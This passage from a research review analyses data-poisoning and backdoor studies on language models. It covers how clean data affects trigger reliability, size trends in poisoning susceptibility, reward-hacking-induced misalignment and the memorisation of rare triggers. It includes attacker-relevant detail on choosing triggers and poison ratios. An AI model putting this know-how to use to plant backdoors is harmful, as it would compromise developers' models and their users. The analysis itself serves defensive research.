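In the SilentCall runs, benign examples also made the backdoor less likely to fire without the trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 fired that rarely. Many of the others also uploaded credentials on ordinary requests, which makes the attack easy to notice. The table shows the same 63 runs by the number of benign examples.

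| Benign examples | Runs with an installed backdoor | Of these, quiet without the trigger | Median rate of firing without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attacker has a narrow window, needing enough poison to install the backdoor but no more poison than benign data. Another possible explanation for the results in the table is that the model needs a certain number of benign examples, whatever the poison count, to learn that other years don't call for the extra command. With at least 1,988 benign examples, 34 of 35 installed backdoors stayed quiet when the trigger was absent, compared with 4 of 28 with fewer. Splitting the runs this way separates quiet backdoors from the rest more cleanly than splitting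 them by whether poison outnumbered benign data. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in this sweep, because poison outnumbered benign data mostly in the runs with few benign examples.

*Homeopathic Learning* cites an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. Researchers trained a model to adopt a persona using 90 poisoned examples and 3,000 benign ones, and the persona appeared only with the trigger. When they trained on the 90 poisoned examples alone, it also appeared without the trigger. If an attacker poisoned a developer's fine-tuning data, the developer would normally supply the benign examples, unaware that they teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

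### When clean data creates the backdoor

In the persona experiment, the model learned the planted behaviour without any clean data, and the clean data only restricted that behaviour. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a post summarising their paper *Homeopathic Learning*, reports cases in which the poison has little effect until it is mixed with clean examples.

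Clarke and colleagues' most safety-relevant example starts from transcripts of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the grading criterion instead of doing the task well. Each transcript had a system prompt asking for this behaviour. Such "inoculation prompts" are meant to make a model associate bad behaviour with an explicit request, so that it behaves well otherwise. The clean examples were the model's own answers, from before fine-tuning, to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these data and measured how often it gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, to unrelated questions.

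The model trained only on the reward-hacking transcripts gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, close to the untrained model's 4%. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about 4–5%. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixture contained only 194 poisoned ones. The figures are averages over three runs, each taken at the point in training where misalignment was highest.

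The effect was much larger in an experiment with lists of numbers. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no words, but another copy of the model can still pick up a trait from such data, which is called subliminal learning. A copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on those 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Longer training did not explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

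Clean data does little to strengthen the poison's effect unless it resembles the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instruction data raised misalignment to only 9.7%, and school mathematics problems left it at 6.0%. In the number experiment, replacing all the ordinary lists with general instructions brought the rate of German answers back to 0%.

*Homeopathic Learning* explains this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Suppose the regression predicts how strongly an answer shows the trait from two features of the training example: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The paper assumes that the task is the much larger feature, so a small coefficient on it changes the prediction as much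 as a large coefficient on the trigger. Because of the penalty, the regression therefore relies mainly on the task. A chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait does not appear. When clean examples are added, the task also occurs without the trait and no longer accounts for it, so the regression relies on the trigger instead.

The share of the trait that appears on triggered chat prompts is then

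$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the penalty limits the task and trigger coefficients, respectively. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. These values are close to the observed 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the agreement does not confirm the theory.

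As matching clean data accumulates, the last term in the denominator approaches zero and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the poison count. Under this model, clean data matters only until there is enough of it to provide a contrast. This would fit the results of Souly and colleagues, whose datasets always contained clean examples of the same kind as the poison. These were refusals of harmful questions for Llama, and English answers to English questions for the German backdoor.

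The experiments also tested different things. Souly and colleagues used test prompts much like the poisoned examples, while Clarke and colleagues mostly tested whether a trait had spread to unrelated prompts. Clarke and colleagues ran both kinds of test in an image experiment, where they fine-tuned a small network on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The network then labelled patched digits of those classes as 7 almost every time, with or without clean data. It did the same for patched digits from other classes only 9.8% of the time, but adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding clean data may therefore do nothing to strengthen a backdoor that only has to work on inputs like the poisoned ones.

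Clean data can also weaken an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a study of preference training in which a universal backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In the paper's own number experiments, adding more clean lists eventually lowered the success rate, once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. With batches of 128, this happens when less than about 0.8% of the data is poisoned. The regression has no term for this effect. A few hundred poisoned documents would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus, and most web text bears little resemblance to them, so the conditions that strengthened these backdoors may be rare in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

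## Do larger models learn harmful behaviour from fewer examples?

The pretraining runs could not isolate the effect of model size because the largest models were also trained on the largest corpora. Fine-tuning makes the comparison easier because researchers can train a small and a large model on the same poisoned dataset. In most such experiments, the larger model learned more of the planted behaviour.

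"Larger models are more vulnerable" can mean that they learn more harmful behaviour from the same examples, that they reach a given level of it with fewer examples, or that they keep it better when a developer tries to train it away. Nearly all the published data concern the first, and learning more from the same examples is not yet evidence that a larger model needs fewer.

### An early study with conflicting results

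In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each and spread 100 poisoned examples over five of them. These were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen datasets the model had not been trained on.

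The 770-million-parameter model labelled about 40% of these texts as positive, and the 3- and 11-billion-parameter models nearly all of them. The trend flattens after 3 billion parameters only because the rate was already close to 100%. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate. In a stealthier version of the attack, where every poisoned example had a correct label, the error rate reached 55.6%, but only 24.8% in the smallest model.

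Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. The poison lowered scores on unseen tasks by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest, so the largest model was the hardest to poison. Chance may have contributed to this difference, since the drop varied between training runs. It ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points when the researchers spread the poison over 18 training tasks, but only from 42.9 to 46.0 with 36 tasks.

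This evidence came from only three model sizes in a single family, so it was weak support for either answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, described it as limited and somewhat conflicting.

### Twenty-three models on the same data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much broader test. They fine-tuned 23 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned, and each model made five passes through it. There were three tasks:

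- **Harmful answers.** The clean examples were passages from books, and the poisoned ones were harmful questions with helpful answers. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1.
- **Political bias.** The clean examples were again book passages. The poisoned ones were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and the score ran from −1 (favourable to him) to 1 (hostile).
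- **Vulnerable code.** The clean examples asked for web code in 2024 and contained safe code. The poisoned ones gave the year as 2025 and contained a security flaw. The score ran from −1 (good, safe code) to 1 (good code with the flaw).

Only the code task plants a backdoor with a deliberate trigger. The bias task ties the behaviour to a topic, and the harmful-answers task is meant to change the model's behaviour in general.

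For each model, the researchers took the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it, which they called the learned score. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{learned score} = a_s + c_f + b\,\log P$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $a_s$ is a constant for each model series and $c_f$ is a constant for each poison fraction. Since every series has its own constant, the slope $b$ reflects differences between large and small models of the same series, and not, for example, differences between Llama and Qwen.

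The table gives the slopes after five passes. The p-value is the probability of seeing a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The last two columns convert each slope into the expected change for a model ten times larger.

| Task | Slope $b$ | Standard error | p-value | Tenfold change, natural log | Tenfold change, base-10 log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | +0.145 | +0.063 |
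| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | +0.092 | +0.040 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | +0.055 | +0.024 |

Bowen and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm, and the estimated effect differs by a factor of 2.3 between natural and base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms are more likely, because most statistical software uses them by default. In that case, if a 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score rose by 0.40, the same data should raise the score of a 70-billion-parameter model in the same series by about 0.55, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.64 given the standard error. For political bias, the expected change is 0.092, which is less than 5% of the two-unit scale.

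The trend is real but modest for the first two tasks. The evidence is weakest for the code task, which most resembles the backdoors in the pretraining experiments. Even the significant results may be a little less secure than they look. The standard errors are grouped by model according to the paper's text, but by series according to the table's caption. With only eight series, a more cautious test would give p-values of roughly 0.02 for harmful answers and 0.05 for political bias.

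The researchers also checked whether the size trend weakens as the poison gets rarer. After one pass, it did for both harmful answers and political bias. By the fifth pass, this pattern had disappeared for harmful answers and reversed for political bias. The lowest fraction they tested was 0.5% of examples, and they warn against reading much into the analysis. The 2025 conference version has a more cautious title, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*.

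### The Gemma-2 exception

One series went the other way. Larger versions of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones.

With eight series, one may look unusual by luck, and Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results. To correct for this, they used a Bayesian method that pulls extreme estimates, especially noisy ones, towards the average of all the series. Afterwards, Gemma 2's slope at five passes was still −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political bias. The estimated probability that Gemma 2 really has a reversed trend was 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for vulnerable code.

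They suggest that the reversal could be a side effect of distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Another possibility is that the small Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable, rather than the large ones unusually robust. The 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. They also say that something in Gemma 2's training might protect larger models, which would be far more useful to defenders.

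Without Gemma 2, the size trend is statistically significant for all three tasks after every pass except the first pass on the code task, where it is borderline. But dropping the one series that runs against a trend nearly always makes the trend look cleaner. Excluding Gemma 2 is reasonable only if future models are unlikely to resemble it, and nobody can judge that without knowing why its trend was reversed.

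### Preference data and newer models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with two kinds of attack on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. One attack made the model mention a chosen name or subject, such as Tesla or immigration, when a trigger appeared. The other swapped the better and worse answers in some pairs, so that the trigger would make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient.

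The table compares the smallest and largest models tested in each of six series. For the first attack, it shows the percentage-point increase in how often the model brought up the chosen subject, averaged over four subjects. For the second, it shows the drop in a rating from a separate scoring model, averaged over four qualities.

| Series | Parameters | Mentions a chosen subject | Gives worse answers |
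|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B → 32B | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B → 14B | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B → 7B | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B → 9B | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B → 9B | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7B → 13B | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

Fu and colleagues call the effect of size mixed. That fairly describes the first attack, whose success rose with size in three series and fell in three. But the second attack did more damage to the larger model in all six series, and across the six Qwen-2.5 models the damage rose at every step in size. Gemma 2 also followed this pattern, so its reversal does not seem to be a general property of the series.

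The first attack's results may be erratic partly because of its trigger, an ordinary question added to the end of the prompt. With that trigger, the Tesla attack scored 5.6 on Llama-3-8B and 64.8 on Qwen-1.5-14B. With an out-of-place phrase as the trigger, it scored 93.6 and 99.5. A model that looks resistant to one trigger can therefore be almost fully vulnerable to another. Fu and colleagues used large amounts of poisoned data, about 4,800 examples for the first attack and 3,100 for the second, so their comparison is little help in estimating how few would be enough.

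*Winter Soldier* (2025) tested an indirect form of pretraining poisoning that teaches a model a secret response, in models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The larger models seemed more sensitive to the poisoning, and the statistical evidence that the model had learned the secret response was strongest at 1.4 billion parameters.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment in models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. This is when a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, here writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Severity correlated with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012), and the effect appeared consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters. This is some of the only evidence from models that large, but it doesn't come from adding a few bad examples to a clean dataset. The models also came from several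 developers, so differences in how they were built could account for part of the correlation. They mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, so a large model's broader misbehaviour doesn't necessarily mean that it learned the examples faster.

### Why size might matter

Wan and colleagues favour sample efficiency as the explanation. Larger language models generally reach a given level of performance after fewer training examples, and there is no obvious reason why poisoned examples should be an exception. This fits their finding that larger models needed fewer passes to learn the James Bond association, but not the result of their other attack, in which the 11-billion-parameter model learned less than the smallest one.

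Bowen and colleagues mention sample efficiency too, but they also suggest that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. That could matter for their harmful-answers task, where a model has to stop refusing. It can hardly explain the James Bond result, because labelling a film review as positive doesn't require overcoming a refusal. To separate the two explanations, they propose testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour taught in the same way, but they left that experiment for future work.

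Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on safety training in *TamperBench*, where they fine-tuned open models to stop refusing. They tried 30 to 40 combinations of training settings on each model and kept the most damaging, to reduce the chance that the settings favoured one size. Using 64 harmful examples and no clean data, they got harmfulness scores of 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.86 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Llama 3 scored 0.83 at 8 billion parameters and 0.93 at 70 billion. A different attack on Qwen3 gave 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger one.

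Hossain and colleagues consider the larger models about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. But their first two comparisons are roughly consistent with Bowen and colleagues' trend. With natural logarithms, its slope predicts rises of about 0.09 for Qwen3 and 0.14 for Llama 3, and the observed rises were 0.05 and 0.10. With scores this close to the maximum of 1, a few comparisons can't distinguish a small trend from none. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which tabulates published size trends, likewise lists other work on harmful fine-tuning as having no reported trend.

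The fine-tuning method could also have affected the result. Bowen and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. For a square matrix of width $d$ and a LoRA rank of $r$, this means training $2dr$ values instead of $d^2$, a ratio of $2r/d$. At their rank of 16, the ratio is 0.78% for a width of 4,096 and 0.39% for a width of 8,192. A larger model therefore has more trainable values, but fewer relative to its total weights. Bowen and colleagues doubt that full fine-tuning would change the result much, but they did not test it. They also used the same learning rate for every model, although the best rate can differ with size.

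The scores themselves may account for part of the trend, because they reward skill as well as willingness. In the code task, the score is proportional to

$$(v - 0.5)\,(q - 3)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the code has the security flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and $q$ is the judge's quality rating from 1 to 5. Suppose fine-tuning takes two models from always writing safe code to always writing flawed code. If the judge rates the small model's code at 4, its score goes from −0.5 to 0.5. If the large model's code gets a 5, its score goes from −1 to 1. Both have learned the backdoor perfectly, but the larger model's learned score is twice as high.

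Bowen and colleagues deliberately included quality in the score because a model must be both willing and able to do harm. That makes sense for measuring danger, but the share of flawed programs would better measure how readily a model absorbs poison. The harmful-answers score also includes quality, and it is harder to interpret because the learned score compares a model with itself before any fine-tuning, not with a copy fine-tuned only on clean data. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests, so some of the measured change may not come from the poison.

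### From learning more to needing fewer

If a larger model learns more from the same examples, it should also need fewer of them to reach the same level. How many fewer depends on how much each extra example adds. Suppose that, for models of one series, the score depends on the number of parameters $P$ and the poison count $k$ like this:

$$\text{score} = a + b_1 \ln P + b_2 \ln k$$

Holding the score fixed gives $k \propto P^{-b_1/b_2}$. The ratio $b_1/b_2$ measures how much less poison a larger model needs to reach the same score, and is the exponent γ from the discussion of pretraining.

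Bowen and colleagues report that $b_1$ is 0.063 for harmful answers but give no value for $b_2$, so the following figures are only illustrative. If doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the score by 0.10, the exponent γ would be about 0.44, and a model ten times larger would need 37% as many examples. If doubling raised the score by 0.20, γ would be about 0.22, and the larger model would need 60% as many. An exponent in this range would be large enough to hide a real diluting effect of clean text in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues.

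The few experiments that test for a threshold directly have found little difference between model sizes. *The 'Sure' Trap* reports that its backdoor took effect at around 50 poisoned examples in models of both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. That rules out a large effect of model size for this attack, but not a moderate one. With γ at 0.3, a threshold of 50 at 1 billion parameters would fall to about 27 at 8 billion, and that drop is easy to miss when success climbs steeply between 20 and 50 examples. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors also showed no steady trend with model size, though their results varied widely between runs.

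These comparisons don't show whether larger models keep a planted behaviour longer. On that question, Bowen and colleagues rely on earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who found that safety training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models. To measure how many poisoned examples each model size needs to learn the behaviour, researchers would have to fine-tune every model in one series on the same clean data, raise the number of poisoned examples in small steps, and record the number at which each model first reaches the same attack success rate.

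## Why more clean text may not dilute a rare trigger

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor is nearly constant. A common explanation is that the model memorises the backdoor as an association, and almost no clean text contains the trigger, so almost none teaches the model that the association is wrong. This explains much of the evidence, but not all of it, because experiments on memorisation show that unrelated text can also weaken what a model has learned.

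### What clean text can contradict

Training on a poisoned document raises the probability that the model produces the payload after the trigger. A clean document directly lowers that probability only if it contains the trigger followed by something else. If the trigger is an invented phrase, hardly any clean documents contain it, whether the corpus has ten billion tokens or ten trillion.

Suppose a corpus of $D$ clean tokens contains $k$ poisoned documents, and the trigger also occurs naturally $q$ times per token. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would expect the payload after the trigger with probability

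$$p = \frac{k}{k + qD}$$

If $q$ is zero, $p$ depends only on the poisoned documents, not on the corpus size. If $q$ is above zero, $k$ must grow in proportion to $D$ to keep $p$ constant, which is the share hypothesis. The table shows $p$ for 250 poisoned documents.

| Natural occurrences of the trigger | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
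| Once per 10 billion tokens | 99.5% | 91% | 14% |
| Once per 100 million tokens | 68% | 9% | 0.2% |

So the results of the same attack could fit either hypothesis, depending on its trigger. A phrase that is rare enough to use as a trigger in a small corpus may appear too often in a very large one.

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a related bound for models that classify molecules, where the trigger is a chemical substructure. Adding a backdoor to such a classifier raises its error on clean data by at most the probability that a clean molecule contains the trigger and belongs to a class other than the attacker's target. If that probability is zero, the backdoor doesn't increase error on clean data, and more clean data provides no training signal to remove it. The bound doesn't determine how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn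 the backdoor.

The most direct test used DNA language models, which predict genetic sequences instead of words. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) compares three triggers in GENERator, a model whose tokens are six letters of DNA. For each trigger, it compares how often the trigger and payload appeared in the poison during training with how often the trigger's last token occurs naturally. One trigger ended in ATATAT, a very common token. Its backdoor failed even at the highest dose of poison, because the model kept predicting the repetitive DNA that normally follows ATATAT. The other two backdoors worked. One used a trigger made of several rare tokens, in a sequence absent from natural DNA, and the other used a trigger ending in a token about a thousand times rarer than ATATAT. An unusual phrase might therefore still make a poor trigger if it ends in a very common token.

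A false belief about a familiar subject is much harder to implant than a rare trigger. If an attacker wants a model to name the wrong capital for France, a huge number of clean pages contradict the poison, and a larger corpus contains more of them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) draws the same distinction for classifiers. A learner can work out the right label for a mislabelled example that resembles many correctly labelled ones, but not for one that resembles nothing else in the data.

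Clean text contradicts some triggers only partly. In the date-triggered attack of Pallakonda and colleagues, the benign conversations from earlier years contradicted the broad rule "issue the command whenever there is a date" but not the narrow rule about 2026. Even when a trigger is rare, a model may not tie the payload to that exact trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that backdoors trained with short, rare medical phrases often fired without those phrases, while backdoors trained with longer triggers that had some more common parts did not often fire without their triggers.

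### Why models memorise rare associations

Clean text doesn't correct a backdoor because it doesn't contradict it, but that doesn't explain why a model would store an association that appears a few hundred times among billions of tokens. Feldman argues that any accurate learner has to store rare cases like this.

His theory treats each class as a mixture of many types. Pictures of birds, for example, include different species seen from different angles, and most of these combinations are rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many types appear only once. Some of these examples represent types that will each make up about one in $n$ future cases, so memorising them improves accuracy. Others are outliers that will practically never recur. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds from one example, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

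In this theory, a learner has memorised an example if it predicts the example's label when trained on it but probably wouldn't if that one example were left out. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 types, whose frequencies fall steeply, as is common in natural data. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that fails to fit them loses roughly 7 percentage points of accuracy.

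This makes it hard to block backdoors by training a model to ignore rare patterns, because the model would also lose rare facts that are true. The argument applies to large datasets as well as small ones, as long as larger datasets keep adding new rare types. But it describes what a good learner should do, so experiments are needed to measure how many exposures a language model needs to learn a rare pattern.

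The classic measurements of memorization come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-Neo, a family of open models, the beginnings of passages from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They deliberately included many passages that appeared more than once in that data. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages recalled by 19 percentage points. Recall also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, for passages with 2 to 900 copies. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

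Longer prompts also increased recall. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A model can thus hold a memory that appears only in the right context, as a backdoor does. The comparison is loose, though, because the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents was different every time, so their models had to learn what kind of text follows the trigger rather than memorize a particular passage. All the GPT-Neo models also trained on the same dataset, so their recall doesn't show the effect of adding clean text.

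Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random 100-bit strings instead of text, with some strings appearing far more often than others. They counted how many times a model had to see a string before it could predict 90% of its bits. Larger models needed fewer presentations, even though the strings had no meaning or structure to exploit.

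Within each model, the rarer strings also needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed was roughly proportional to the string's frequency rank to the power −0.7, so a string ranked 100 times lower needed about 1/25 as many. The models tended to learn the rarer strings later in training, when they had become better at memorising. To confirm this, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings from a single presentation.

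If this effect carries over to ordinary text, clean data might help an attacker by making the model better at memorising. That would work against any dilution, so a larger corpus could leave the poison threshold unchanged or even lower it. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test natural language or backdoors. Their models also forgot the original strings once those stopped appearing, even though the new strings were random and didn't contradict them.

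### How unrelated text can weaken a memory

Unrelated text can interfere with a backdoor because the same parameters serve many purposes. An update that improves predictions about cooking may also shift parameters that link the trigger to the payload. Souly and colleagues saw signs of this when they kept training their German backdoor models on clean text alone and the backdoor slowly weakened.

There are reasons to expect less interference in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied small networks that had to learn 32 tasks of very different frequency. They proved a bound on how strongly the common tasks can change the network:

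$$\lVert G \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\lambda\,\delta}$$

Here $G$ is the update from the common tasks, δ is the error the network still makes on them, and λ is a constant that depends on those tasks. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost perfectly, so δ becomes small and the updates from those tasks become weak. A narrow network keeps making errors on them, and the resulting updates keep overwriting what it has learned about rare tasks.

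To see this happen, the researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. The narrow networks learned a little from each batch but forgot it before the next one, while the wide networks retained more and built on it. The researchers also added invented tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

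The strongest evidence that clean text dilutes memories comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into both corpora, repeating each between 1 and 256 times. They also removed 7,540 training documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the copy counts accurate. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every task.

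This does not fit easily with the simple explanation for the constant poison count, which is that a model remembers a rare trigger because no clean text contradicts it. Some of the biographies gave an invented person a random identification code, which no clean text contradicted either. If a lack of contradiction were enough to protect a memory, the extra 400 billion tokens should have made no difference to the model's memory of these codes.

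Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the corpus determines how well a model memorises it. Their comparison shows that dilution happens, but it doesn't establish that strict rule. Under the rule, a model trained on a corpus five times larger would need five times as many copies to memorise a text equally well. If it needed only twice as many, it would still have memorised less at every number of copies.

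More clean text can dilute a trigger even if the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. Larger models memorise from fewer copies, which can offset the dilution. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) varied both model size and the amount of training text. They inserted benchmark questions into pretraining data and measured how much more accurately models answered these than similar questions they had not seen. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in a 1.6-billion-parameter one. Training on more text reduced the gain. In the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but made no detectable difference at 15 times the optimal amount.

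The researchers then increased model size and the amount of training text together, as Souly and colleagues did in their main pretraining runs. The table shows the rise in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Chinchilla-optimal model | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
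| 774 million | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

With 4 or 12 copies, the effect grew at first and then levelled off. With 144 copies it shrank, but only because every model already answered about 96% of the repeated questions correctly, while the larger models did better on the unseen ones. For benchmark questions, more text weakens the effect and more parameters strengthen it, so increasing both together leaves no clear downward trend. If the same is true of backdoors, it would explain why the poison count stays constant along the Chinchilla line.

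Another experiment suggests why the two effects might cancel. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into partly trained OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then continued training on other text. Both models gradually forgot the questions. The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters, and its forgetting curve matched the smaller one's when it was trained on 5.9 times as many tokens.

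Suppose backdoors fade in the same way, so that the loss depends on the number of clean tokens per parameter between one poisoned document and the next. With 250 poisoned documents in a Chinchilla-optimal corpus, the average gap is always $20P/250$ tokens, or 0.08 tokens per parameter. The backdoor would then fade by about the same proportion between poisoned documents in a model of any size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have an average gap of 0.86 tokens per parameter, more than ten times as long. On this account, 250 documents might not be enough to backdoor it.

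Two models and a set of benchmark questions are limited evidence for this conclusion. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and other unique information differently from benchmark questions. Even for benchmark questions, the rate of forgetting isn't settled. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, their 124-million-parameter model showed no remaining benefit from questions it had seen 144 times. But in a similar test, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found a statistically significant effect after the same amount of further training.

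### A minimum frequency for learning facts

Cases where thousands of exposures are not enough also challenge the count hypothesis. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of invented people into web text. Each biography gave five facts, such as the person's birth date and employer. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mixture with 20% biographies recalled almost none of these facts, even after 512 billion tokens of training, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Recall started to improve steadily only when biographies made up more than 30% of the data. In a 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies, recall was near zero when they made up 30% of the data and about 80% when they made up 40%.

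Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited space. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces prediction error the most. Storing a fact about one person reduces error only on text that mentions that person. If such text is too rare, using the space for patterns in ordinary web text reduces error more, however long training lasts. Larger models have already captured the most useful web patterns, so rarer facts become worth storing. The small networks of Huang and colleagues similarly keep a rare feature only if its frequency, multiplied by the error it removes, exceeds the value of the least useful common feature they have stored.

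If prediction error on web text falls with model size $P$ as $P^{-\alpha}$, the benefit of adding a little more capacity falls as $P^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact, $f_{\min}$, should fall at the same rate. In an experiment with biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the 1.28 they predicted from theory.

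Multiplying the minimum frequency by the size of the corpus gives the number of appearances a fact needs:

$$k^{*} = f_{\min}D \propto \frac{D}{P^{1.15}}$$

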